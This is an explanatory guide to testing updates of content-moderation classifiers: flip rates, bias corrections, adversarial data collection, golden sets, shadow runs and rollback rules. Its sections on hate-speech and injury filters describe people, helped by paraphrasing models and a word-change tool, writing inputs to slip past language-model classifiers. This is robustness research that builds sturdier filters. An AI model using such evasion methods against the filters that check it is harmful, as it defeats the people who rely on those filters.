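*Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) studied image classifiers that gain a batch of new labels in each round. Active learning methods generally choose which images to label with the aim of improving accuracy, assuming that flips will become rarer as a result. Flips did become rarer on CIFAR10, which has ten categories, but on CIFAR100 they became more common between rounds even though accuracy kept rising.

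The mix of labels also affected the flip rate. In a test with 15 categories, the rate fell over time when all the categories were equally common, but rose when categories that were rare in training were common in the test set and common ones were rare. The same could happen in moderation, where reviewers see mostly flagged posts and the labelled mix seldom matches the traffic. However, the experiment used pictures, so an operator can't use it to estimate the size of the effect in moderation.

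Benkert and colleagues also tested a way of choosing labels that targets flips:

1. Compare the current model's predictions on unlabelled items with those of the previous round's model.
2. Keep the items whose predicted category has changed.
3. Estimate which of the new predictions are wrong, using a small labelled set to decide how many to select.
4. Choose the next items to label from that group.

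On CINIC10, a set of 270,000 pictures, they combined this with a common method that picks the items the model is least certain about. After about 20 rounds, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.6% and the negative flip rate fell from 10.1% to 8.9%. The results were less consistent across other datasets and selection methods, and sometimes one measure improved while the other got worse.

Random variation probably caused much of the flip rate near 10% in a single round, because the researchers trained every model from scratch each time. The idea of labelling changed predictions is more useful than these figures. When a classifier has only two answers, every changed decision is either a fix or a new error, and a delegate can tell which by reading the post.

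### Adding harmless uses of identity words

The main experiments on text measured whether wrong flags or missed violations became more common, rather than counting flips item by item. This is closer to what an operator needs, but it can hide changes that cancel out.

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied a classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all training comments. About 10% of the training comments were toxic, so roughly 60% of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic.

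The researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the 127,820 training comments, without relabelling any comments. The passages used the most affected identity words harmlessly, and the researchers added enough of them to bring the share of toxic text for each word into line with the average, separately for short and long comments. They assumed that article text was not toxic, and a check of 1,000 examples confirmed this for 99.5%.

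To test the result, the researchers put 51 identity terms into template sentences. Half of the sentences were toxic, such as "I hate all" followed by the name of a group. They measured how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate and added up the gaps, then did the same for false negatives. A control model received 4,620 random passages instead, and the researchers trained each version ten times.

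| Model | Total gap in false positives | Total gap in false negatives | Ranking score on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1 | 36.7 | 0.960 |
| Random passages added | 77.7 | 36.9 | 0.957 |
| Harmless uses of identity words added | 52.9 | 30.7 | 0.959 |

The model ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about as well as before, while the gap in false positives shrank by 29%. The control makes it unlikely that extra text alone narrowed the gap. Many informal reports of a successful correction lack such a control.

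This is good evidence that a targeted correction can reduce one kind of unfairness without obvious damage elsewhere. The corrected model may still have missed more abuse, because the gap measures differences between terms. If the model had missed 10% more toxic sentences for every term equally, the total gap would have stayed the same. The ranking score on the template sentences rose slightly, from 0.952 to 0.960, which makes a broad loss less likely, but the templates were much simpler than real abuse. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), by some of the same researchers, addressed both limits by introducing measures based on how scores vary across groups and a large test set of real comments.

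### Writing posts to fool a hate-speech classifier

In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), twenty trained annotators wrote posts intended to fool a classifier, other annotators checked the labels, and experts settled disputed cases. The researchers then trained a new model with the added posts and repeated the process, for four rounds and 41,255 posts in all. From the second round on, half the posts were copies of others, edited just enough to reverse the correct label.

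The first model had learned from 468,928 entries in existing datasets, and 54.7% of the annotators' posts fooled it. The fourth was harder to fool, at 27.7%, even though the annotators had become more skilled. The paper's table shows that both kinds of error fell. Wrong flags on acceptable posts dropped from 64.6% to 23.7%, and misses on hateful ones from 49.2% to 31.7%. (The text of the paper gives these pairs the other way round, but only the table's order matches the totals.)

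On HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short test cases, accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth. The second model judged 91% of the hateful cases correctly but only 67% of the acceptable ones, so it wrongly flagged more acceptable cases than the first model had. Its overall accuracy still rose to about 84% because 69% of the cases are hateful. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this side effect when deciding whether to release the model.

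The new training posts may help explain this. In the first round, 65% of them were hateful, and none was paired with an edited version that reversed the label. By the fourth model, after rounds with equal numbers of hateful and acceptable posts, accuracy was 95% on hateful cases and 93% on acceptable ones. The researchers did not isolate the cause, but the results are consistent with the argument for training on contrasting pairs.

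Vidgen and colleagues also trained models on different mixtures of old and new posts. The table shows the models' macro-F1 scores, out of 100, on first-round posts and on the more realistic third-round posts, which annotators based on material from real hate sites.

| Training data | First-round test | Third-round test |
|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets (first model) | 44.8 | 66.1 |
| First-round posts alone | 92.2 | 47.7 |
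| Existing datasets and first-round posts | 88.8 | 67.2 |
| The same, with first-round posts counted five times (second model) | 90.2 | 62.9 |

Training on the corrections alone gave the best score on posts like the corrections and by far the worst on the others. Keeping the old data prevented nearly all of that loss. Counting the new posts five times gained about one point on the first test and lost four on the second, so the second model did worse on the third-round posts than the model it replaced. But the third model, which counted the second-round posts a hundred times, did better on the third-round test than a version without the extra weight.

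The experiment also exposed a problem with using a small group of delegates, which is that a classifier can learn their writing habits along with the rule. Some annotators wrote many posts to a formula, changing only the group they insulted, until the researchers banned the practice. In the second round, models scored well on posts by annotators whose work was in the training data but substantially worse on posts by others. The researchers therefore made sure that about half of each test set came from annotators who had contributed no training data.

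These results came from invented posts, more than half of them hateful. At a 7% error rate on acceptable posts, the classifier would wrongly flag about 69,000 posts a month on the forum. The real number would probably be much lower because HateCheck's acceptable cases are deliberately difficult, but the experiment did not include a sample of ordinary traffic to measure the difference. Some second-round instructions also targeted weaknesses that HateCheck tests, so the rise to 95% may slightly overstate the improvement.

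### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a classifier to reject any sentence from a story generator in which a character was injured, and they tested it on ordinary items. They wanted it to miss almost nothing, so they set the rejection threshold very low, at a score of about 0.2%.

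The researchers corrected the classifier in three steps. First, contractors wrote injurious sentences that the classifier let through. Then a language model paraphrased those sentences. Finally, contractors used a tool that suggested word changes to lower the classifier's score. The researchers removed an old example for each new one, so each new training set had 166,210 examples.

| Training data | Injurious sentences missed | Acceptable sentences rejected |
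|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% |
| With handwritten attacks | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases added | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% |
| With tool-assisted attacks added | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% |

The final classifier was harder to fool. Contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a mistake, up from 13, and the remaining mistakes were less blatant. Three rounds of corrections aimed only at missed injuries caused no lasting increase in over-blocking, which ended slightly lower than it began.

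Over-blocking increased partway through the corrections. At the same threshold, the classifier with paraphrases rejected about 2,200 more acceptable sentences than the original did, from a test set of roughly 97,600. The two or three missed injuries are too few to show whether the true miss rate on ordinary sentences changed.

Errors also had very different consequences than they do in moderation. A story generator can replace a rejected sentence with another, so losing a quarter of the acceptable sentences hardly affected the quality of the stories. At the same rate, the forum would wrongly flag nearly 250,000 posts a month.

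### When hard examples taught the wrong lesson

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) compared hard examples with the same number of ordinary examples from similar writers, which neither the hate-speech nor the injury project did. The researchers randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages either in the ordinary way or while trying to fool a model, with a bonus for each success. They then trained models on equal numbers of questions of each kind.

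Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests and worse across twelve unrelated sets of questions. The table gives a comparison that is particularly useful for relabelling. It shows the percentage of answers that a model called RoBERTa got exactly right after training on about 11,300 questions from one of three groups. The adversarial writers were trying to fool a different model, BERT.

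| Training questions | Test questions that fooled BERT | Questions from the original dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 41.4% |
| Random selection from the same writers | 48.0% | 50.6% |
| Written without a model | 42.9% | 51.0% |

Keeping the failed attempts lowered the score on the hard test by about one point and raised the score on the original questions by nine. On the forum, a delegate who searches for errors will also read many posts that the classifier judged correctly. The delegate's labels for these posts are worth keeping for training, even though they correct nothing.

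Mixing in old data solved only part of the problem. When the researchers added the original 23,100 training questions, all three groups scored about 73% on the original questions. But on new questions that people had written without a model, models trained on the mixture with successful attacks scored 58%, while those trained on the mixture with ordinary questions scored 75%. Adding old data protects accuracy on the kinds of content it contains, but a forum whose members have moved on to new subjects could still lose accuracy on those subjects.

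Answering questions is a different task from applying a rule, so these effects may differ in size for content classifiers. But the pattern matches the results of the hate-speech models trained only on first-round posts, and the collapse Gao and colleagues saw when they retrained Pinterest's model mainly on its known errors. Kaushik and colleagues also cite work in which people edited existing texts to reverse the correct label. Models trained on the original and edited texts together did better on unfamiliar data, which suggests that the choice of hard examples matters more than whether to use them.

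### Corrections by users themselves

Users do not generally improve a model by telling engineers which words mislead it, as they did in the "ha" repair on Italian Wikipedia. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) tested the effect of letting people change which features a classifier used to decide whether a text was positive or negative. In experiments with people and in computer simulations, these changes did not improve the model on average, and they could make it worse on new texts through overfitting.

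One reason is that a person who looks at only a few mistakes sees accidental patterns as well as real ones. Someone who notices that three misjudged reviews contain "quiet" may remove the word, even though it was useful in hundreds of others. This is worse if the person found the pattern in the training data, because the model then counts the same weak evidence twice.

The Italian patrollers had many reports to work from and knew the language. This may explain the difference, but nobody has tested it directly. The finding is a reason to have the delegate supply labels and explanations and to have an engineer change the model's inputs, since the engineer can check the change on other posts.

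### Removing one shortcut and strengthening another

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably in use. For example, a model may rely on grass in the background to recognise cows, and so fail to recognise a cow on a beach. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that reducing an image model's reliance on one shortcut could increase its reliance on another. They named the effect after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

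The forum could have the same problem with the reclaimed slur. If training teaches the classifier to give "dyke" less weight, it has to separate abusive posts from friendly ones in some other way. It might learn to recognise insults, which would be an improvement. It might also start treating "you" as a sign of abuse and flag friendly birthday messages that contain no slur. A test on posts containing "dyke" would not reveal that error.

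Researchers have not established how often this happens. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, leaves measuring how shortcuts influence one another to future research. *MiMu* (2025), which tests a method on images and text, says the effect of such interactions is unknown. It also suggests that a weak shortcut can sometimes make a model rely less on a strong one, so the influence need not be harmful. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) argues that any set of corrective edits covers only some of a model's shortcuts, and that there has been no theory of when partial coverage backfires.

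The usual tests of these corrections probably make the problem look rarer than it is. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a typical test checks whether the model avoids the known shortcut, but not whether it now uses meaningful features. The Whac-A-Mole result is therefore a good reason to check more than the corrected word, but it can't be used to predict how much harm a particular update will do.

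### How much of this evidence applies to moderation

The table compares the three text experiments that corrected a filter with two cases from live platforms.

| Work | What the classifier judged | Who supplied the corrections | Wrong flags and misses | Test on ordinary items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | Wikipedia comments | Researchers, from articles | Both, on template sentences | Yes, with one overall score |
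| Vidgen and colleagues | Hate speech | Trained annotators | Both | No |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Injuries in stories | Paid contractors | Both | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | Low-quality Pinterest content | Reviewers' past decisions | Mainly misses | Yes, from the following month |
| Halfaker and Geiger | Damaging Wikipedia edits | Volunteers, through reports | No separate figures | No figures given |

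None of these five studies covers the whole process, in which an operator gives outsiders authority to relabel, trains on their labels, and then measures both kinds of error on ordinary traffic. The Wikipedia repair comes closest to real delegation but has the weakest measurements. The injury filter has good measurements, but its task was very different from content moderation, and its contractors followed a definition the researchers had written.

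The evidence that corrections can cause side effects is still fairly strong. The second hate-speech model got worse on acceptable posts, and Pinterest's model got much worse when its new training data consisted mainly of known errors. Both results involve the kinds of content that platforms moderate. The question-answering experiment adds a randomised comparison, which both of those lack. The image studies show that some flips occur even without a correction.

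There is also good evidence that correcting a classifier doesn't have to damage it. The identity-word correction left the overall ranking score almost unchanged, the injury filter ended with slightly less over-blocking, and the fourth hate-speech model did better than the first on both hateful and acceptable cases. All three projects kept most of their old training data, and the hate-speech and identity-word projects also balanced the labels they added. These choices probably explain much of the difference between the good and bad results, but the researchers changed several things at once, so they cannot tell how much each choice contributed.

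Most of these experiments used models that are now outdated. The identity-word study used a small neural network of a type that developers have largely replaced, and the hate-speech and injury projects fine-tuned language models from around 2020. An operator who corrects a newer model by rewriting its policy avoids training flips but can change many decisions at once, and the older experiments are little help in predicting how many of those changes will be mistakes.

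A direct experiment could be small. Researchers could have delegates relabel several hundred posts from one slice, then train ten models with the new labels and ten with the old labels on the same posts. Random variation would cause flips in both groups, so any extra flips in the first group would be the effect of the delegates' labels. Most of the effort would go into getting reliable judgments on enough ordinary posts to count missed violations, which are rare. People other than the delegates would have to make those judgments.

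## Testing an update for new blind spots

An operator with an update ready for release can't wait for better research before testing it. Suppose the forum's engineers have trained the classifier on the delegate's labels for the reclaimed slur. The new model classifies posts containing the slur much better, but it has also learned to associate "you" with abuse. It wrongly flags 200 friendly birthday messages a month that the old model passed. These messages make up 0.02% of the forum's traffic, and nobody at the forum knows about the errors yet.

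### Freezing the old model

The engineers should start by saving an exact copy of the old classifier, including its threshold, word lists, prompts and the version of the rules it applied. They need the copy to compare with the new classifier, and to restore if the release goes badly. An operator that rents its model may be unable to save a copy, and the company that supplies the model can replace it without notice. The operator can at least save the old model's decisions on a fixed set of posts, and run those posts again whenever it suspects a change.

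### Golden sets

A golden set is a fixed, carefully labelled collection of items that every new model must handle correctly before release. Bursztein recommends including both known attacks and normal content representative of the system. The forum might choose 500 posts, including plain death threats, the motorcycle announcement and misclassified posts that members reported in earlier years.

Testing an update against the golden set requires no new labels. It shows when an old error has returned or an update has gone badly wrong, but it covers only the cases someone has already thought of. If the golden set contains no birthday messages, an update that misclassifies them will pass.

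Golden sets also go out of date, just as training data does. Majumdar and colleagues warn anyone who trains on their Bluesky data that content, policies and labels will shift, and suggest collecting data continuously. If the forum revised its policy as heavily as Xiaohongshu did, about 100 of the 500 labels in its golden set would become wrong, and a model that followed the new policy would fail the test.

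Engineers can also spoil a golden set by using it. When a model fails on an item, the quickest remedy is to add that item to the training data, but a later pass may then show only that the model has memorised it. Repeated testing causes a milder version of this problem. Suppose engineers test 20 versions of a model on the same 500 posts, and each version's true accuracy is 90%. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 92.5% by luck. Balachandran (2026) argues in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that fixed test suites can't reflect current traffic and that repeated use exhausts them.

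The forum can keep part of the golden set away from the people who train the model, and search the training data for near copies of its posts. It can also replace a quarter of the set every three months with recent posts.

### Functional tests

Functional tests check one ability at a time. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 of them for hate-speech classifiers, based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 staff at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover ways of expressing hate, and eleven cover acceptable posts that resemble it. The table shows how Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, did on five of the tests in December 2020.

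| Test | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | 133 | 100% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | 144 | 66.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 28.4% |
| Posts that quote hate in order to condemn it | 173 | 15.6% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 133 | 3.8% |

Perspective's overall accuracy of 76.6% doesn't show these differences. Even the score on a single test can hide a pattern. In the reclaimed-slur test, one of the other models classified all 15 cases with one slur correctly and all 47 cases with three other slurs incorrectly. None of the cases in that test uses "dyke", so the forum would have to write its own cases for that word.

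Röttger and colleagues say that a good score shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. Their cases are single English posts with no surrounding conversation, and they left out subjects such as humour, where people disagree about the right label. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. The English cases are also public, so a newer language model may have been trained on them.

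Another kind of functional test makes a small edit that shouldn't change the answer. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) presents a tool that adds spaces, typing errors or capital letters to labelled texts, then compares two versions of a classifier on the texts that both classified correctly before the edit. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of answers unaffected by added spaces fell from 69% to 45%. The tool flagged 16 such declines in 81 comparisons and classed 11 as serious enough to block a release.

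The old model in that example was poor, and none of the tasks was moderation. But the method suits moderation well, since people trying to evade a filter often add spaces or misspell words.

### Comparing results by slice

Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) explain in *CASPER* that engineers should compare versions by slice because one changed answer may mean little and an overall score doesn't show which behaviour has changed. They describe a rule under which an update fails if its performance on any slice drops below a threshold, such as the previous version's score.

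This check can find damage to a small group of posts if someone has named the group and labelled enough posts in it. The rule also produces many false alarms when applied strictly. If the forum tests 40 slices and each has a 5% chance of failing by luck, there is an 87% chance at least one will fail. The forum should retest a failed slice on new posts before it blocks the release.

### Running both models on the same posts

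In the next check, the new model scores live posts and records its decisions, but only the old model's decisions take effect. Bursztein calls this a dark launch. It tests the update on current traffic without affecting any member.

Reviewers then need to read only the posts on which the models disagree. Balachandran explains that if both models make the same decision about a post, they are both right or both wrong, so the post adds nothing to the difference between their error rates.

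Suppose the forum's models disagree on 5,000 posts in a month.

| Type of disagreement | Posts in a month | Expected in a random 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 3,800 | 228 |
| New errors on birthday messages | 200 | 12 |
| Other new errors | 1,000 | 60 |
| Total | 5,000 | 300 |

The 200 birthday messages make up 4% of the disagreements, so a review of 300 disagreements should find about twelve. A random check of 2,000 posts from all traffic has about a 67% chance of containing none of them (0.9998 multiplied by itself 2,000 times). A moderator would have to read about 15,000 random posts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which would take 25 hours at ten posts a minute. Reading about 75 of the disagreements would give the same chance.

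Balachandran tested a procedure that labels sampled disagreements until the evidence is sufficient. Among updates that needed labelling, it used a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when reviewers labelled random items. These results come from replayed data, but the saving follows from the arithmetic and should carry over to live moderation systems.

The procedure also approves an update without any labels if the models disagree so rarely that the error rate could not have risen by more than the operator allows. In the tests, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. This could be dangerous on the forum, where the models disagree on 0.5% of posts. An operator willing to accept a one-point rise in errors would release the update without reading any posts, yet the disagreements could include 5,000 new missed violations, half of all the violations on the forum. The operator needs separate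 error limits for violating posts, acceptable posts and important subsets of posts.

An operator may not be able to avoid the comparison by predicting which decisions an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals available when a language model answers and found none that worked in every setting.

A silent run can also expose practical problems. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (2025) describes running a new classifier of news articles alongside the existing system for two weeks. The team worried that the content had changed since the offline test, that the live computing environment might differ, and that reviewers might get too many articles. One option, which included a large new source of news, would have raised the number of articles to review each week from 46 to an estimated 951.

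Two weeks may not include an election, a football final or a Pride march, so the forum can also run both models on older posts from such periods, although those posts won't contain this year's slang.

A blind spot that both models share never appears among their disagreements. The old classifier misses 450 of the 500 abusive dialect posts each month. If the new one misses the same 450, the comparison does not reveal them. Benkert and colleagues note that their method, which looks for changed predictions, also cannot separate items that both models got right from items that both got wrong. The silent run can therefore show that an update is no worse than the old model, which may itself have been bad.

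### Reading the disagreements

As with ordinary relabelling, reviewers should judge each post before they learn what either model decided.

In the forum's sample, fixes outnumber new errors by 228 to 72. A team that looked only at this ratio would probably release the update and miss the birthday problem. To find it, someone has to sort the 72 new errors by theme, as the Italian patrollers did with their reports, and the twelve similar messages should then stand out. The forum can then collect 50 more birthday messages, including ones the new model passed, and measure how often the model misclassifies them.

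Sorting the disagreements by direction also helps. New missed violations can appear only among posts that the old model flagged and the new one passed, and new wrong flags only among posts that the old model passed and the new one flagged. If nearly all the disagreements go one way, a single sample may contain too few of the other kind, so the forum should sample each direction separately.

### Searching for slices nobody has named

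Programs can do some of this sorting by grouping similar errors, with mixed results. Plumb and colleagues trained image classifiers to have known blind spots, then tested four methods for finding them. The methods found between 43% and 88% of the blind spots in simple artificial images, but only 9% to 48% in real photographs, even with a more lenient definition of success. They did worse when a model had several blind spots. Most also did worse when a blind spot was narrow, and one made up of two hundred birthday messages in a million posts is very narrow.

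People can also misread what a program finds. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of pictures and asked them to describe where a model was weak. The researchers then tested each description on a new sample of pictures. They counted it as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the pictures that matched it.

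| How the pictures were chosen | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino, a search program | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, a search program | 49% |
| Random misclassified pictures | 35% |

PlaneSpot found the most blind spots in Plumb and colleagues' main tests, but finding a group doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. The number of pictures that fitted a description had no significant association with whether the description was correct.

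There is less evidence on text. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that repeatedly picks a comment to be labelled as inside or outside a given slice, using a dataset of toxic and non-toxic comments. On several slices, it reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. Slices about women or Christians needed a few hundred labels, while accuracy on some slices based on readers' reactions, such as sadness, barely improved with under a thousand. People had defined all these slices beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show that the program could discover an unsuspected one. The program could still help the forum find more birthday messages once a reviewer had noticed a few.

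*CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for images, separates two causes of error. A model may misjudge a concept, or it may recognise each concept correctly but fail on a rare combination. On the forum, the classifier might not recognise a reclaimed slur, or it might handle dialect and sarcasm well on their own but fail on sarcastic posts in dialect. The method requires a list of concepts and an additional model, so a small forum would probably do better with a patient reviewer using a spreadsheet.

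A search that checks enough groups will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of posts of every kind, and a program examines 1,000 groups of 20 posts. About 16 groups will contain four or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 20%. *GH-ESD* (2025) therefore adds a statistical check of each suspected group, and *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) says researchers must keep the search separate from validation. The forum should test a suspected group on posts that the search didn't use.

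### Who should judge the update

The people who supplied the corrections should not be the only ones to judge the result. Suppose a delegate mislabels 10% of the posts in a slice, and the new model learns to reproduce the delegate's labels perfectly. The delegate will judge the model to be always right, although its true accuracy on that slice is 90%. Delegates may also judge the model too favourably because they want their own work to succeed.

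Excluding them altogether would waste their knowledge. The forum can ask another dialect speaker who hasn't seen the training labels to judge the same posts separately.

In *Wikibench*, Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) show how much the choice of judges can matter. They built a system in which Wikipedia editors choose edits for a test set, label them, discuss disagreements and agree on a main label. The system also keeps each editor's own label and records whether they were unsure. In a field study, twelve editors assembled 757 edits.

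Kuo and colleagues used these edits to compare the damage model from ORES with Revert Risk, its intended replacement. On a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ORES scored 0.84 and Revert Risk 0.79. The developers' test, based on undone edits, had favoured Revert Risk. In one case, a vandal kept undoing an editor's repair. Revert Risk rated the repair high-risk, although it wasn't damaging.

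To check the labels, the researchers also had five other editors judge 33 edits on which Wikibench's labels differed from those of an older system that had used one labeller per edit. The editors didn't see the earlier labels, and their consensus matched Wikibench's labels more often than the older system's.

This is preliminary evidence from a few English Wikipedia editors. In the set, 61% of the edits were damaging, compared with about 4% of those used to build the English ORES model. The set is useful for comparing how models rank edits, but an operator still needs a random sample to estimate how many wrong flags either model would produce in normal use.

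### Releasing in stages

Next, the forum can let the new model decide on 5% of posts for a week, then 25%, then all of them. This staged release can reveal problems that arise only when the model's decisions take effect, such as an overloaded review queue, a surge of appeals or spammers changing their methods.

This step mainly limits the harm from whatever the earlier checks missed. It is a poor way to find a small slice of new errors. In the first week, the model would wrongly flag two or three birthday messages, and if one author in ten appeals, the forum would probably receive no appeals. A slice of newly missed violations would be even harder to notice, because their authors have no reason to complain.

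### What a clean random sample proves

Random audits should continue after release, to measure the classifier's performance as well as to supply training labels. They can find errors that both models share and errors that nobody thought to look for, but only if those errors are common enough to appear in the sample and the reviewer can recognise them.

The rule of three gives a quick way to interpret a sample with no errors. If reviewers find none in n random items, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule comes from asking which error rate p would leave only a 5% chance of a clean sample:

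(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a moderator checks 2,000 random posts and finds no new errors, the rate of new errors is probably below 0.15%. But 0.15% of the forum's traffic is 1,500 posts a month, so the model could misclassify all 200 birthday messages and still be well within that limit.

To estimate the error rate on a slice, the operator has to count only posts from that slice. A random sample of 2,000 posts would contain about 100 in the dialect. Even if the model classified all 100 correctly, its error rate on the dialect could still be as high as 3%, or 1,500 of the 50,000 monthly posts. The same sample would contain, on average, fewer than one of the affected birthday messages. To show that the model wrongly flags fewer than 10% of birthday messages, a reviewer would need to check about 30 random ones and find no errors.

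### Rolling back

The operator should decide before release what would make it return to the old model, because a team that has spent weeks on an update can easily explain away bad results.

Under the old model, a monthly audit of 5,000 unflagged posts finds about ten missed violations. The forum could decide to roll back the update if an audit finds 20 or more, which has only about a 0.3% chance of happening if nothing has changed. But if the update doubled missed violations to 4,000 a month, the audit would find 20 or more only about half the time. A lower limit would catch more bad updates but would also cause more false alarms.

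Checking too often also causes false alarms. If the forum tests each day's results separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks. Balachandran's procedure uses error margins that stay valid however often the operator checks the results. A small forum could instead set its review dates in advance.

Rolling back the update brings back the old errors. If the new model's only fault is that it wrongly flags birthday messages, the forum could keep it and have a moderator review those flags until engineers repair it. If the update misses threats, the forum should restore the old model immediately and investigate afterwards.

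### A release checklist

These limits are examples for a forum of this size. An operator should set stricter ones where a missed violation could lead to serious harm.

| Check | Go ahead if |
|---|---|
| Saved copy of the old model | Engineers have restored it successfully in a trial |
| Golden set of 500 posts | The new model makes no errors under the current rules |
| Functional tests | No score falls by more than five points, and the model misses no direct threats |
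| Named slices, 200 new posts each | The new model makes at most five more errors than the old one in any slice |
| Two-week silent run, 300 disagreements | Fixes outnumber new errors by at least two to one, and no theme accounts for five or more new errors |
| Independent review | Someone who supplied no corrections has judged at least half of the disagreements |
| One week at 5% of posts, then one at 25% | Appeals and the review queue, adjusted for the share of posts, grow by less than a quarter |
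| Monthly audit of 5,000 unflagged posts | Reviewers find fewer than 20 missed violations; otherwise, roll back |

The faulty update could pass every check listed above the silent run. It would have about a 99% chance of failing the silent run if the reviewers sorted the new errors by theme. Two people each spending 30 seconds on every one of the 300 disagreements would need five hours in total, or two and a half hours each.
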